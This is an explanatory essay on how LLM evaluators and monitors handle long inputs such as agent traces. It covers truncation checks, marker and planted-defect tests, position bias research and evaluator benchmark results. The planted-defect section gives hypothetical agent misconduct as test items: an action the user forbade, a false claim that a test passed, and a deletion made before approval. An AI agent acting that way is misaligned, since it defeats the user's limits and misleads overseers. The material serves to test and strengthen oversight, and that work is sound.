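The verdict is a weak signal of truncation, so the most reliable checks don't depend on it. The first is to count the tokens before sending them, using the target model's own tokenizer and including the instructions, the tool definitions and the material under review. The count should start from the original files, because a count of the finished prompt will miss anything an earlier program dropped.

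The second check compares this count with the number of input tokens the provider reports after the call. A short test prompt shows how many tokens the service adds. If a script sends 184,000 tokens and the provider reports 131,072, about 53,000 are missing. A reported count that stays the same for inputs of different lengths is also a strong sign of a limit, even if the number sent is unknown.

This comparison cannot show which text is missing, and a small cut can fall within the error of an estimated count. The provider's figure may also leave out text the provider stored from an earlier request, or reflect the prompt before a later component shortened it. A matching count shows that the expected amount of text arrived, but not that the model used it.

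The third check stops an oversized item before the call to the model. Pall's corrected script finds the longest combination of question, reference answer and model answer, estimates its length in tokens, and adds a 25% margin plus 150 tokens for the output. It sets the context window to that size, then checks that every prompt fits. None of the 4,128 prompts was too long.

Checking the length of every item is much safer than checking the average, since truncation may affect only the longest items. But the check depends on the token estimate, and if the script assumes four characters per token, a 25% margin is far too small for agent logs. The check also covers only the limits its author knows about.

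Stored data can reveal past cuts. In Pall's study, the software that saved the answers cut them at 200, 300 or 500 characters, depending on the model, before they reached the evaluator. Pall found that 554 of the 4,128 answers (13.4%) were exactly as long as their model's limit. An answer can end there by chance, but such a large number suggests that most of them were cut.

Pall then looked at only the questions where all twelve answers were below their limits. This left 190 of 344 questions, because a single cut answer excluded a question. One of the study's main findings was that a model based on DeepSeek-R1 came last when software compared its answers word for word with the references, but tied for first when answers the evaluator judged correct also counted. This was still true on the 190 questions, although the model tied with four others instead of one.

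The storage limits may still have lowered some scores. Pall later reran eleven of the models and stored their complete answers. Average accuracy under word-for-word comparison rose by only 0.7 percentage points, but the DeepSeek model's rose by 10.6. Pall had also changed the output limits for most of the models and the route used to reach some of them, so the storage limits may not explain the whole increase.

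### Markers at the start, middle and end

Markers can show where text is missing. A marker is a short random code, such as "7F3K9", that a tester adds to the material on its own line. The procedure has four steps:

1. Generate new codes for each test and keep them out of the instructions, so the model can find them only in the material.
2. Insert one code at the start, one in the middle and one at the very end of the original files, before any other program processes them.
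3. Send the material through the normal evaluation software and ask the model to list every code it finds.
4. Have a program compare the list with the codes that were inserted.

The position of the markers matters more than their number. Suppose a cut removes the last 5% of the input, and a tester has placed ten markers at random. Each marker has a 95% chance of being in the part that remains, so the chance that all ten survive and the test misses the cut is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The tester would need 59 random markers to reduce that chance below 5%.

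A marker at the very end of the input always reveals a cut there, provided the model reports the markers it receives, but it does not reveal cuts at the start or in the middle. Evenly spaced markers can reveal cuts anywhere. With 21 markers, one at each end and one every 5% in between, any continuous cut of more than 5% must remove at least one. In the example trace, that means a marker every 30,000 tokens.

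Many small cuts can still fall between the markers. A limit on each tool result, like the one that misled Im's verifier, would not remove a marker placed between two steps. To detect these cuts, the tester has to place markers at the ends of long tool results.

If a marker is missing from the list, either the text containing it did not reach the model or the model received it but left it out. Comparing the token counts usually shows which. If the list includes the marker, that line arrived, but the model may still not have used the text around it. The result applies only to the inputs and settings tested, so the test is worth repeating after a change of model, server or software version.

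Bryan recommends a simpler version, asking a question that can be answered only from the end of the document. This requires no changes to the file and works in an ordinary chat application. However, the model might guess the answer from the rest of the document, and a correct answer does not rule out a cut in the middle.

### Planted defects and reordered sections

Markers test whether text reaches the evaluator, but testing whether the evaluator acts on that text requires planted defects. A tester starts with material that people have already checked and adds errors the evaluator should find. In a trace, this could be an action the user had forbidden or a false claim that a test had passed. The tester should spread the errors across the whole input and record where each one is.

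The tester should first show the evaluator each planted error in a short excerpt that contains everything needed to recognise it. If the evaluator misses an error there, the problem is its ability or its instructions, and that error can't be used to test how it handles long inputs. The tester then puts the remaining errors into the full input and counts how many the evaluator reports. Having the evaluator review the same material without the planted errors shows how often it reports defects that do not exist.

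Combining the checks can help locate a loss. If the evaluator finds an error in the excerpt but not in the full input, and also fails to report the marker next to it, the text probably never arrived. If the token counts match and the evaluator reports the marker, the text arrived but did not affect the verdict.

Small tests give only a rough estimate. If an evaluator finds seven of ten planted defects, its measured detection rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 89%. The result also applies only to defects similar to the planted ones. A planted defect may stand out because its style differs from the surrounding text, which inflates the measured rate. It is also often a single line, while real defects can depend on several distant passages.

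Reordering the input can reveal a loss without planted errors. It suits material whose sections do not depend on each other, such as separate contracts or source files. The tester runs the evaluator several times on the original order, then moves the last third to the front and repeats the same number of runs. If the evaluator reports defects in those sections only after the move, it probably missed them before because of their position. Each order needs several runs because findings can vary between runs on the same input.

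Reordering cannot show whether text was cut or the model overlooked it, so the tester still has to compare token counts. It is also unsuitable for most agent traces, where the order of events is part of the evidence. If a user approves a deletion after the agent has made it, moving the approval earlier would make a violation look like a permitted action. With a trace, the tester can instead give the evaluator only one section and the user's original request, then check whether it reports defects that were missing from the full review.

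## How position and length affect what a model uses

Most research on overlooked text uses questions with one known answer, so researchers can put the answer at a chosen place in a long input and see whether the model finds it. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment that gave the best-known position effect its name.

### One document in different places

Liu and colleagues took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. For each question they assembled 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, one containing the answer and the rest covering related subjects without containing it. They then changed only where the answer passage appeared in the input, so any change in accuracy came from its position.

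Accuracy was highest when the answer was at the start or end of the input and lowest when it was in the middle, which gives a U-shaped curve. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when it received only the answer passage, and 56.1% when it received no passages. With 20 or 30 passages and the answer in the worst position, it scored lower than it did with no passages.

The 4,000-token and 16,000-token versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo performed almost identically on inputs that fit in both context windows.

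The effect already depended on the model and the task. In a simpler test, models had to find one pair in a list of random identifiers. Claude 1.3 was nearly perfect at every position, while the larger GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% at its worst position in a list of 300 pairs. Putting the request both before and after the list raised that score to 100%, but the same change hardly helped with the Wikipedia passages.

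Later tests on longer inputs often found a different curve. *HELMET* (2024) found that, at lengths up to 128,000 tokens, models generally did best with text near the end and often did better with text in the middle than at the start. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) proposed an explanation in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, after testing six open models with windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. The U-shape was strongest when the input filled no more than half of a model's window. Beyond that, only text near the end kept its advantage.

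The 600,000-token example trace fills 60% of a million-token window. If the same pattern holds at that window size, a model would use the final steps best and would not use the user's opening request especially well. This is an extrapolation, because the largest window in the study was about an eighth as large.

### How attention spreads over a longer input

One proposed cause lies in attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier tokens to produce the next one. The model scores every available token for how well it matches what is needed, then converts the scores into weights that add up to one. The weight of a token with score s is e^s divided by the sum of e raised to each token's score.

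Suppose one relevant token has a score of 8 and every other token has a score of 0. Since e^8 is about 2,981, the relevant token gets about half of the weight in an input of 3,000 tokens. In an input of 600,000 tokens, it gets about 0.5%. To keep half of the weight, its score would have to rise to about 13.3, the natural logarithm of 600,000.

This dilution follows from arithmetic, but how much it reduces accuracy depends on whether trained models produce sharp enough scores. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) argues that dilution causes failures to pick the right document from very large collections. One correction it examines multiplies the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the collection's size, consistent with the calculation above.

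Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, directly measured how much attention five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters gave to a sentence hidden in other text. The models had to recall a code from that sentence. Attention to the sentence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how well they did, while input length explained 2% to 8%. This is a correlation, since the study did not alter the attention to see whether the answers changed. The correlation also came mostly from prompts that contained contradictory codes. Without contradictions, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variation.

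### Why the ends have an advantage

Dilution explains why longer inputs are harder, but not why models use the middle least well. To explain that, researchers point to the causal mask, a rule in most language models that lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. A model applies attention in many layers, and the first token can feed into every later token in each layer. Its content can therefore reach the end of the input by many routes, while a late token's content has few.

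Models also have residual connections, which carry each token's own content forward unchanged alongside what attention adds. These favour the last token. The table shows both effects in a toy model with ten tokens, two layers and evenly spread attention. The figures are each token's share of the influence on the final result. In the right-hand column, half of each token's content passes through unchanged.

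| Token | Causal mask only | Mask and residual connections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 12% |
| 5 | 8% | 7% |
| 9 | 2% | 6% |
| 10 | 1% | 30% |

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derived the general formula behind this calculation and compared it with an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model. The predicted and measured influence had a rank correlation of 0.99. After training, the model's influence curve still had an overall U-shape, with extra peaks at the boundaries between documents.

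This shows that the bias exists before a model has learned anything, but not that it causes wrong answers. Chowdhury explicitly does not claim that influence measures retrieval accuracy. The peak at the end is only at the very last token, as the drop to 6% at token 9 shows. In a real prompt, that token is usually part of the question or the formatting after it, so the peak alone cannot help a passage a few thousand tokens earlier. Chowdhury reports that training spreads the peak backwards, so the advantage of late passages would come partly from training.

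Position encodings, which represent the relative positions of tokens, may add to that advantage. Several common kinds weaken the link between distant tokens. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) analyses this as a trade-off between the mask, which favours the start, and the encodings, which favour nearby text. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) adds residual connections to the analysis and finds broad, often U-shaped curves. Removing the encoding from Chowdhury's untrained model made almost no difference, so encodings are not needed for the initial bias, though they may still matter once a model has learned to use them.

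### What training adds

Training gives a model far fewer examples of long distances between tokens than of short ones. A training text of 4,096 tokens contains 4,095 pairs of neighbouring tokens but only one pair that is 4,095 tokens apart. If every training text were that long, distances in the top third of the range would account for about a ninth of all pairs. Most texts are shorter, so the actual share is smaller.

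*Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (2024) compared models trained on texts of 2,000 and 4,000 tokens. Both could use about 1,280 tokens effectively once that distance between tokens had occurred about 100 billion times in their training. This supports the idea that more exposure to a distance during training helps a model use it, although exposure also increases with the total amount of training.

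Experiments that change a model's training give more direct evidence. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) describes further training of a Mistral model on questions whose answers depended on short segments, of about 128 tokens, inside inputs of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. This training made the loss in the middle much smaller. Training can also produce the effect. In a second paper titled *Lost in the Middle* (2025), models trained only to repeat the latest items in a list favoured the end, while models also trained to recall whole lists developed the U-shaped pattern.

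Architecture and training therefore both affect the curve. How much each contributes in current commercial models remains conjecture, because outside researchers can test the models' answers but cannot inspect their attention or training data.

### Length when the model can find the text

A model that finds the relevant text may still use it badly. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, separated finding the text from using it by making the text as easy as possible to find. They split short problems into evidence and a question, put the evidence at the start and the question at the end, and filled the space between with essays. The problems were school mathematics, multiple-choice questions from the MMLU test, programming, and adding three numbers from a list of 50.

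To check retrieval, Du and colleagues asked the model in a separate call to recite the evidence and the question, and counted any deviation as a failure. At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems exactly, as well as it did without the essays, but its accuracy on the same problems fell by 24.2%. They report losses of 13.9% to 85% across their experiments.

The recitation took place in a separate call, so it shows that the model could find the evidence when told to copy it, but not that it used the evidence when solving the problem. In another of their experiments, which is more convincing on this point, Mistral 7B first copied out the relevant text, then solved the problem from that copy alone. On mathematics problems with 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised its accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. The model had found enough to answer many problems that it got wrong when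 the essays were still in its input.

The content of the essays might have distracted the models, so Du and colleagues replaced the essays with spaces. At 30,000 tokens, Llama still lost 48% on the adding task and Mistral lost 30% on mathematics. There were still losses of up to 20% when the evidence came after all the spaces, directly before the question, so the distance between evidence and question could not explain all of the loss.

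The final test masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it, though the filler still counted toward the position numbers. Masked tokens take no share of the attention, so they should not dilute it, yet accuracy fell by 7.9 to 50 percentage points at 30,000 masked tokens.

Liu (2026) disputes that masking isolates the effect of length. In the code-recall task, adding 32,000 tokens of visible neutral text, such as random numbers, did not lower Qwen2.5-1.5B's score, but masking the same text lowered it by 46 points. Masking leaves a long jump in the position numbers that never occurs in training, and this jump may cause the drop.

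Spaces can also hurt performance. Liu gave the same small model MMLU questions with no filler and with three kinds of filler, each 4,096 tokens long.

| Filler | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text, visible | 57.5% |
| Neutral text, masked | 53.9% |
| Spaces | 36.0% |

Neutral text lowered the score by 1.6 points, while the same length of spaces lowered it by 23.1. Some of the loss that Du and colleagues attribute to length probably comes from how unusual thousands of consecutive spaces are. But Liu (2026) did not test visible neutral text on MMLU at greater lengths, so it is still unknown whether length alone harms reasoning at 30,000 tokens.

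The spaces generally lowered larger models' scores less. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost one point on MMLU and seven on mathematics, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on mathematics. Claude reportedly lost 67.6 points on MMLU, but Du and colleagues list identical figures for two of its other tasks, which suggests a copying error in that part of the results.

### Similar but wrong text

Real inputs usually contain distractors, passages that resemble the answer without being it, rather than neutral filler. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested their effect as part of a study of 18 models. Chroma sells retrieval software, which selects passages to put in a prompt, so it benefits commercially if models perform badly on long inputs, but it published the code, which lets others repeat the tests.

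In one test, the model had to find the best writing advice that the narrator had received from a college classmate. The input also contained distractors that a careful reader could rule out, such as advice from a professor or a high school classmate. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew with input length. Claude models tended to respond that they could not find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one.

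In a related test without distractors, Chroma placed the answer at 11 different positions and found no notable position effect. A model can therefore pass a position test and still fail on a long input for other reasons.

Chroma also tested models on 306 questions about chat histories, giving them either the full history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. Letting models reason first improved their results on both versions, but a gap remained. The short prompts came from labels that already identified the relevant parts, so this comparison shows the most that good selection could achieve. Retrieval software has to find those parts itself and will miss some.

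Unexpectedly, all 18 models found the answer more easily when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding essays than when it left the essays intact. Chroma does not explain why. If this holds more widely, tests with shuffled filler overstate how well models perform on ordinary documents.

The code-recall study gives a more extreme result, but it is harder to interpret. When Liu replaced neutral text with sentences in the same form as the answer, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Most of the loss came from sentences that gave the same item a different code. Nothing in the prompt appears to indicate which code is correct, so even a perfect reader would have to guess. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens where the other sentences concerned different items, accuracy stayed between 97% and 100%.

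Agent traces are full of near matches. An agent may open several versions of one file or run the same test ten times with different results. A question about the final version then has many plausible wrong answers, although the order of events usually shows which answer is right.

### Results from 2026

Developers now report much smaller losses on some long inputs. A common test, MRCR, gives the model a long conversation with several nearly identical requests and asks for the response to a particular one, such as the third, so the model has to handle distractors as well as length.

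The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* reports a score of 76% for that model at one million tokens, compared with 18.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. R&D World quotes Google's figures for Gemini 3 Pro, and All Things How lists results for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The software developer Simon Willison reports GPT-6 Astra's results on OpenAI's own eight-item test, which is apparently a version of MRCR.

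| Model | Shorter input | Longer input | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% at 128,000 tokens | 26.3% at 1 million | R&D World |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% at 256,000 | 78.3% at 1 million | All Things How |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% at 256,000 | 32.2% at 1 million | All Things How |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% at 256,000 to 512,000 | 96.3% at 512,000 to 1 million | Willison |

R&D World cautions that developers measured their own models and that versions of the test differ in difficulty, so small differences between rows mean little. The drop within a row is more informative. Gemini 3 Pro lost about two thirds of its score between 128,000 and one million tokens, while Astra lost less than four points between its two ranges.

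The two Claude rows show that a newer model can be worse at handling long inputs. Opus 4.7 scored higher than Opus 4.6 on software engineering tests but got less than half of Opus 4.6's score on MRCR at one million tokens. A team that changes models cannot assume that the new one will handle long inputs as well as the old one did.

On other tasks, losses appear at much shorter lengths. *General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, October 2026) tested Jev, a model that chooses among fixed options without writing text, alongside the text-generating models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3. On LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, Jev's accuracy fell from 93.5% on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% at around 20,000. The other two models also lost accuracy beyond 16,000 tokens.

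The longer LongBench inputs were different examples from the shorter ones and may simply have been harder. Accuracy also fell with length in two other tests, which mostly avoid this problem by setting the length directly at 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. One of them is based on NoLiMa, a benchmark where the question and the evidence share few words. In one NoLiMa example, the question is who has been to Helsinki, and the evidence says only that a person lives next to the Kiasma museum. To identify that sentence as relevant, the model has to use the fact that the museum is in Helsinki.

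Duan and colleagues also sorted the answers to one set of questions by the position of the supporting sentence. All three models did worst when it was near the middle, where Jev scored 80.4%. Restricting a model to fixed options did not remove the U-shape. The inputs were short by current standards, so the result fits Veseli and colleagues' finding that accuracy in the middle suffers most when the input fills a modest part of the window.

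*PersonaMem-v3* (2026) found a similar dip in questions about a person's history. Accuracy was 7% to 10% lower when the evidence came from the middle of the history, even when the system kept a larger written memory. Old preferences often recur in later records, so the test does not fully isolate the effect of position.

The contrast with Astra's scores may reflect differences between the models as much as between the tasks, since Duan and colleagues did not include Astra in their long-input tests. But the questions in MRCR and GraphWalks specify what to find, so a high score does not show how well the same model would recognise relevant text whose wording does not help identify it.

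## How evaluators' judgments change as inputs grow

In a retrieval test, a model looks for the answer to a specific question. When the instruction is "Find any errors in this report", an error could be a wrong date, an invented source or a faulty calculation, so the evaluator has to decide whether anything is wrong with each passage.

Some defects are omissions, so no passage contains them. To notice that a safety report leaves out a failed test, an evaluator has to know that the test belongs there and check that no page mentions it. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which Qwen3-Max, acting as the evaluator, overlooked a similar gap. A user had asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The answer, about 12,000 tokens long, covered the simulation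 software at length but gave only a few sentences to the uncertain orientation. Qwen3-Max gave the answer an overall score of 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

Some defects can be found only by comparing two passages. A budget on page 3 and a total on page 70 can each look correct and still contradict each other. A document with 10 sections has 45 pairs of sections to compare, and one with 40 sections has 780, so the number of comparisons grows much faster than the document's length.

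Reference material can help evaluators judge long inputs much better, but the gain depends on the task. In one task from Chen and colleagues, the evaluator reads a long chain of reasoning and decides whether its final answer is correct. Eight evaluators averaged 54.9% without help and 81.7% with a reference answer. The reasoning was equally long in both cases, but the reference reduced the review to little more than comparing answers. Reference material helped less with research reports, which have no single right answer. It raised the average from 54.8% to 62.7% on one set of reports and from 41.8% to 42.1% on another.

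### Long contexts and long outputs

An evaluator's input can be long because the context is long, such as a 300-page contract supplied with a 200-word summary, or because the output under review is long, such as a 100-page report written in reply to a one-line request.

When the context is long, the evaluator has few claims to check, but it must search more text for the passages that support or contradict each one and rule out more near matches. A longer output adds more claims to check, any of which could be wrong.

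A longer output can make the right verdict easier or harder to reach. Suppose an evaluator catches each defect with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, and fails any report in which it finds one. It wrongly passes 20% of reports with one defect, but only 0.03% of reports with five. If it has to list every defect, it succeeds on 80% of reports with one defect and 33% of reports with five. Reports without defects are more likely to fail as they get longer. If the evaluator wrongly flags 1% of sound pages, a 100-page report without defects has a 63% chance of failing.

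The detection rate may also fall with length, which would change these figures. Translation evaluators, for example, report fewer errors in longer texts. Agent traces add both to the material being judged and to the context, because the evaluator judges the whole trace and needs the early steps to understand the later ones.

### Answers judged against a long context

*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduced Long-RewardBench, a benchmark that tests reward models on long contexts. Reward models score or rank a model's answers, and developers use the results in training. Most of the models tested on it write out a judgment, as other LLM evaluators do.

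The benchmark uses questions, contexts and reference answers from existing collections. Several models answered each question, and an automatic metric scored the answers. For summaries, the metric was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of an answer's word sequence matches the reference. The answer with the higher score counted as the correct choice. The benchmark has 1,000 pairs of answers to compare and 900 sets of two to four answers to rank.

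In half of the pairs, the same model wrote both answers. To make one of them worse, Tang and colleagues altered the model's input, for example by cutting 4,000 to 32,000 tokens of context or adding 4,000 to 8,000 tokens of distracting text. Many of these pairs in effect test whether an evaluator can recognise an answer that another model wrote from truncated input.

The first experiment tested Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-8B and two models specially trained as evaluators. The tasks were questions about a single document and synthetic reasoning problems. For each kind of task, the experiment used 150 pairs from each of seven length ranges up to 128,000 tokens.

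Most of the models did well on contexts under 1,000 tokens, and the best scored nearly 100% on the document questions. At 4,000 tokens, all four models scored below the 50% expected from guessing, and none stayed consistently above 50% at greater lengths. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model did about as well as the 70-billion-parameter models. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0% on the synthetic problems at 128,000 tokens.

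Guessing between two answers cannot explain a score of 0%. Tang and colleagues read the outputs and found two common patterns. Some outputs ignored the required format or judged the answers without regard to the context. In others, the explanation contradicted the verdict, for instance by favouring the answer that the evaluator did not choose.

Another result suggests that much of the loss comes from format. Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B scored between 49% and 60% on each kind of pairwise task, but 0% when it had to rank two answers instead of choosing one, which is nearly the same decision.

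The distinction matters because software can detect some of these failures. A parser rejects an output that contains no verdict, and a separate call can check whether an explanation supports the verdict that follows it. A well-formed verdict that is not based on the context is harder to catch. A team with labelled examples can run the evaluator again without the context, and if its accuracy hardly changes, the context probably had little influence on its verdicts.

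The labels can also be wrong, because an automatic metric can score the worse answer higher. This is a particular risk with summaries, where a good answer may use different words from the reference. Tang and colleagues reduced the risk by choosing pairs in which the better answer usually scored 40% to 80% higher than the other. Even so, some of an evaluator's apparent errors may be correct judgments on pairs that the metric mislabeled.

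Training removed much of the loss. Tang and colleagues first had a strong model judge answers using only the relevant parts of each context, then trained smaller models to reach the same judgments from the full contexts. A further stage rewarded explanations that agreed with the verdict. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on pairs at 128,000 tokens rose from 25.2% to 87.0%, while its score on a benchmark of short inputs fell from 81.5% to 78.1%.

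Two standard methods of extending another model's context window to 128,000 tokens produced a smaller gain, and a larger loss on short inputs. Much of the original failure therefore seems to have come from a lack of training in judging long inputs, which a larger window does not provide.

### Newer evaluators on the same benchmark

The models in that first experiment are now old. In November 2026, Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, used Long-RewardBench as part of a comparison between 14 decision models (Jev and others that choose among fixed options) and four evaluators that generate text: Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning, and GPT-5.6 with and without reasoning.

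The long-context test used 243 pairs with contexts from about 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. The table shows results for the 216 pairs that fit within the input limit of Kev-4B, a four-billion-parameter decision model. The table also includes two models from a fuller test by Tang and colleagues, which covered all seven task types in the benchmark.

| Evaluator | Tested by | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
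|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Tang and colleagues | 74.9% | 59.7% | 44.5% | 32.8% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tang and colleagues | 57.9% | 49.0% | 57.5% | 56.5% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | Subramanian | 83.1% | 84.7% | 72.9% | 80.5% | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Subramanian | 79.7% | 71.2% | 64.6% | 73.2% | 66.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Subramanian | 72.9% | 76.3% | 75.0% | 58.5% | 55.6% |
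| Kev-4B | Subramanian | 78.0% | 59.3% | 56.2% | 56.1% | 44.4% |

GPT-5.6 averaged 81% and showed no steady decline. Kev-4B was statistically indistinguishable from all four generative evaluators at 4,000 tokens but lost almost 19 points at 8,000. A team that tested only short inputs could have chosen it as a cheap substitute and discovered the drop later.

The longest range contains only nine pairs, of which Kev-4B judged four correctly (44.4%) and GPT-5.6 eight (88.9%). Their 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from about 19% to 73% for Kev-4B and about 57% to 98% for GPT-5.6. The evidence for Kev-4B's weakness is much stronger across all 216 pairs, where it scored 62.5%, significantly below every generative evaluator.

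The dip at 16,000 tokens probably has little to do with length. Opus 5.5 and both versions of GPT-5.6 scored lowest there and did better at 32,000, which suggests that the sample happened to include harder pairs in that range.

The models' ranking on short inputs did not predict their ranking on long ones. On JudgeBench, a set of short answers that are objectively right or wrong, Opus 5.5 scored 94.7% and GPT-5.6 without reasoning scored 84.4%. On the full set of 243 long-context pairs, Opus scored 71.8% and GPT-5.6 scored 81.3%. Reasoning raised GPT-5.6's score by almost nine points on JudgeBench but by only 1.4 points on the long pairs.

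Errors in the automatic labels could explain part of this, because they limit the score of even a perfect evaluator. A difference in how well the two models use long contexts would also fit the figures. Expert labels for the pairs on which Opus and GPT-5.6 disagree would help separate these explanations.

### Long outputs and long reasoning

In June 2026, Chen and colleagues introduced LongJudgeBench, a benchmark with expert labels. The outputs to judge average about 9,250 tokens, compared with 446 for JudgeBench. They include research reports, scientific surveys, stories, reasoning chains and clinical reviews.

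The evaluators did poorly overall, averaging 56.4% accuracy across the 32 combinations of model and instructions that Chen and colleagues tested. Some combinations included a scoring guide, reference material or both. The best combination reached 67.4%. Chen and colleagues counted a verdict as wrong if the input exceeded the context window or the model refused to score it, so these figures include some practical failures.

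To see how length affected the results, the study divided each dataset into four equal groups by output length. Four of the stronger models judged the outputs without a scoring guide or reference material.

| Material | Average length in tokens | Accuracy as outputs get longer |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific surveys | 28,758 | Generally falls |
| Research reports in Chinese, as plain text | 18,013 | Peaks around the second-shortest group |
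| Research reports in Chinese and English, with original layout | 10,131 | Generally falls |
| Clinical reviews | 4,764 | No clear pattern |
| Creative writing | 3,509 | Does not fall; rises for some models |
| Reasoning chains | 3,053 | Generally falls |

Chen and colleagues conclude that accuracy does not simply fall as outputs get longer. Token counts do not distinguish the datasets where accuracy falls from the others. Accuracy changes in the same direction for surveys and reasoning chains, although the median length is 35,900 tokens for surveys and 1,700 for reasoning chains.

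The nature of the task is a better explanation. An evaluator needs to take in a whole survey to judge its structure, whereas a few pages of a story may show enough of its style to support a preference. Models also tend to write longer reasoning chains for difficult problems, so the longest chains may be harder to check because of the problem rather than their length.

When an evaluator compares two long outputs, their order can also affect its judgment. Chen and colleagues had the models judge pairs of creative texts, then judge each pair again with the order swapped. They counted how often a model chose the text in the same position both times, which would happen half the time if it guessed at random.

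GPT-4o-mini did so for 78.7% of the pairs and DeepSeek-V4-Flash for 62.0%, so both had a real preference for one position. Kimi-K2.6 did so for only 10.6%. The test included no shorter texts, so it does not establish that length caused the preference. But at least with some models, a single comparison of two long texts may depend heavily on which comes first.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *LRBench and Judge-R1*, examined reasoning as well as answers. LRBench contains more than 100,000 examples from medicine, law and academic review, labelled for violations of six principles, including logical correctness, factual consistency and support from the context. They found that leading evaluators struggled to identify subtle reasoning errors in long contexts.

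A correct conclusion can hide such an error. If a medical argument reaches the right diagnosis from a misread test result, an evaluator that compares only the diagnosis with the reference will pass it. Human labels can miss these errors too, since people overlook small mistakes in long arguments, as Zhao and colleagues point out. An evaluator that finds a real error the annotators missed would then lose marks.

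Judge-R1, a trained evaluator, searches for evidence over several turns before it decides. It outperformed single-turn evaluators across all the subjects and principles. The improvement could come from the searches, the training or both, but it is consistent with the idea that one reading is often not enough for this kind of review.

### Models, tasks and the lengths tested

Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the models tested. On Long-RewardBench inputs of 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 49.0% and 64.7%, and GPT-5.6 scored between 72.9% and 88.9%. The samples and instructions differed, so the gap is only approximate, but it is too large to treat the 2025 results as a fixed limit on what evaluators can do. Kev-4B and Haiku 5.5, which were released later, still lose accuracy as inputs grow within that token range.

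The choice of tasks matters just as much. In the first experiment by Tang and colleagues, which had two kinds of task, Llama-3.3-70B scored below 50% at 4,000 tokens. In their test of all seven kinds, it scored 74.9% at that length, and Qwen2.5-72B improved with length, from 61.4% at 4,000 tokens to 80.8% at 128,000.

Longer inputs probably did not make the same decisions easier. The mix of tasks also changes with length. Across the whole benchmark, questions about a single document rise from 4% of items at 4,000 tokens to 45% at 128,000, while safety questions fall from 24% to none. The average at each length therefore reflects both the type of task and the amount of text.

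The good results are also limited to the lengths tested. GPT-5.6 performed steadily on contexts of up to about 64,000 tokens, roughly a third of the 180,000 tokens in a single call on the example trace. A May 2026 study of agent traces found that frontier models used as classifiers miss more problems in much longer transcripts. This is compatible with GPT-5.6's results because the material and lengths were different.

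A more direct test would keep the decision the same and change only the length. For long contexts, a tester could take short items with reliable labels and add realistic background material that doesn't change the correct verdict. For long outputs, the tester could plant the same defects in a short report and in a longer version extended with defect-free pages. The tester should give the short and long versions to the same evaluator with the same instructions, and count missing verdicts separately from wrong ones.

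## Scoped evaluation of one part or question at a time

In scoped evaluation, each call to the evaluator receives one part of the material, one narrow question about it, or both. The 600,000-token example trace divides into 40 chunks of 15,000 tokens, and if all 40 calls finish, coverage is 100% even with a 200,000-token window. However, each call has less information about everything outside its scope, so it can miss defects that show up only when two parts are compared.

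### Ways to set a scope

| Scope | Input to each call | Procedure and output | Cost on the example trace | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed chunk | 15,000 consecutive tokens | A program cuts by token count; each call lists the defects in its chunk | 600,000 tokens plus 40 copies of the instructions | Defects that depend on two distant chunks |
| Natural unit | A chapter, source file or workflow step | A program cuts at headings, file ends or step markers; each call lists the defects in its unit | The same text, in calls of uneven size | Units that are sound alone but do not fit together |
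| One claim | A statement and the passages found for it | A model extracts claims, software searches for evidence, and a call marks each claim as supported or not | Depends on the number of claims | Omissions, and evidence that the search does not find |
| One criterion | The material and a single question | Each criterion gets its own call, which returns a pass or fail | 600,000 tokens per criterion | Defects that no criterion describes |
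| Parts the evaluator opens | A list of files or steps, with search and read tools | The model chooses what to open and when to stop, then gives a verdict | Varies from run to run | Anything in the parts it leaves closed |

Splitting the input into natural units, such as steps, keeps a tool call together with its result, while splitting at a fixed length can separate them. But one step may be a single sentence and the next a 150,000-token test log, so a long unit often needs to be split further into fixed-length chunks.

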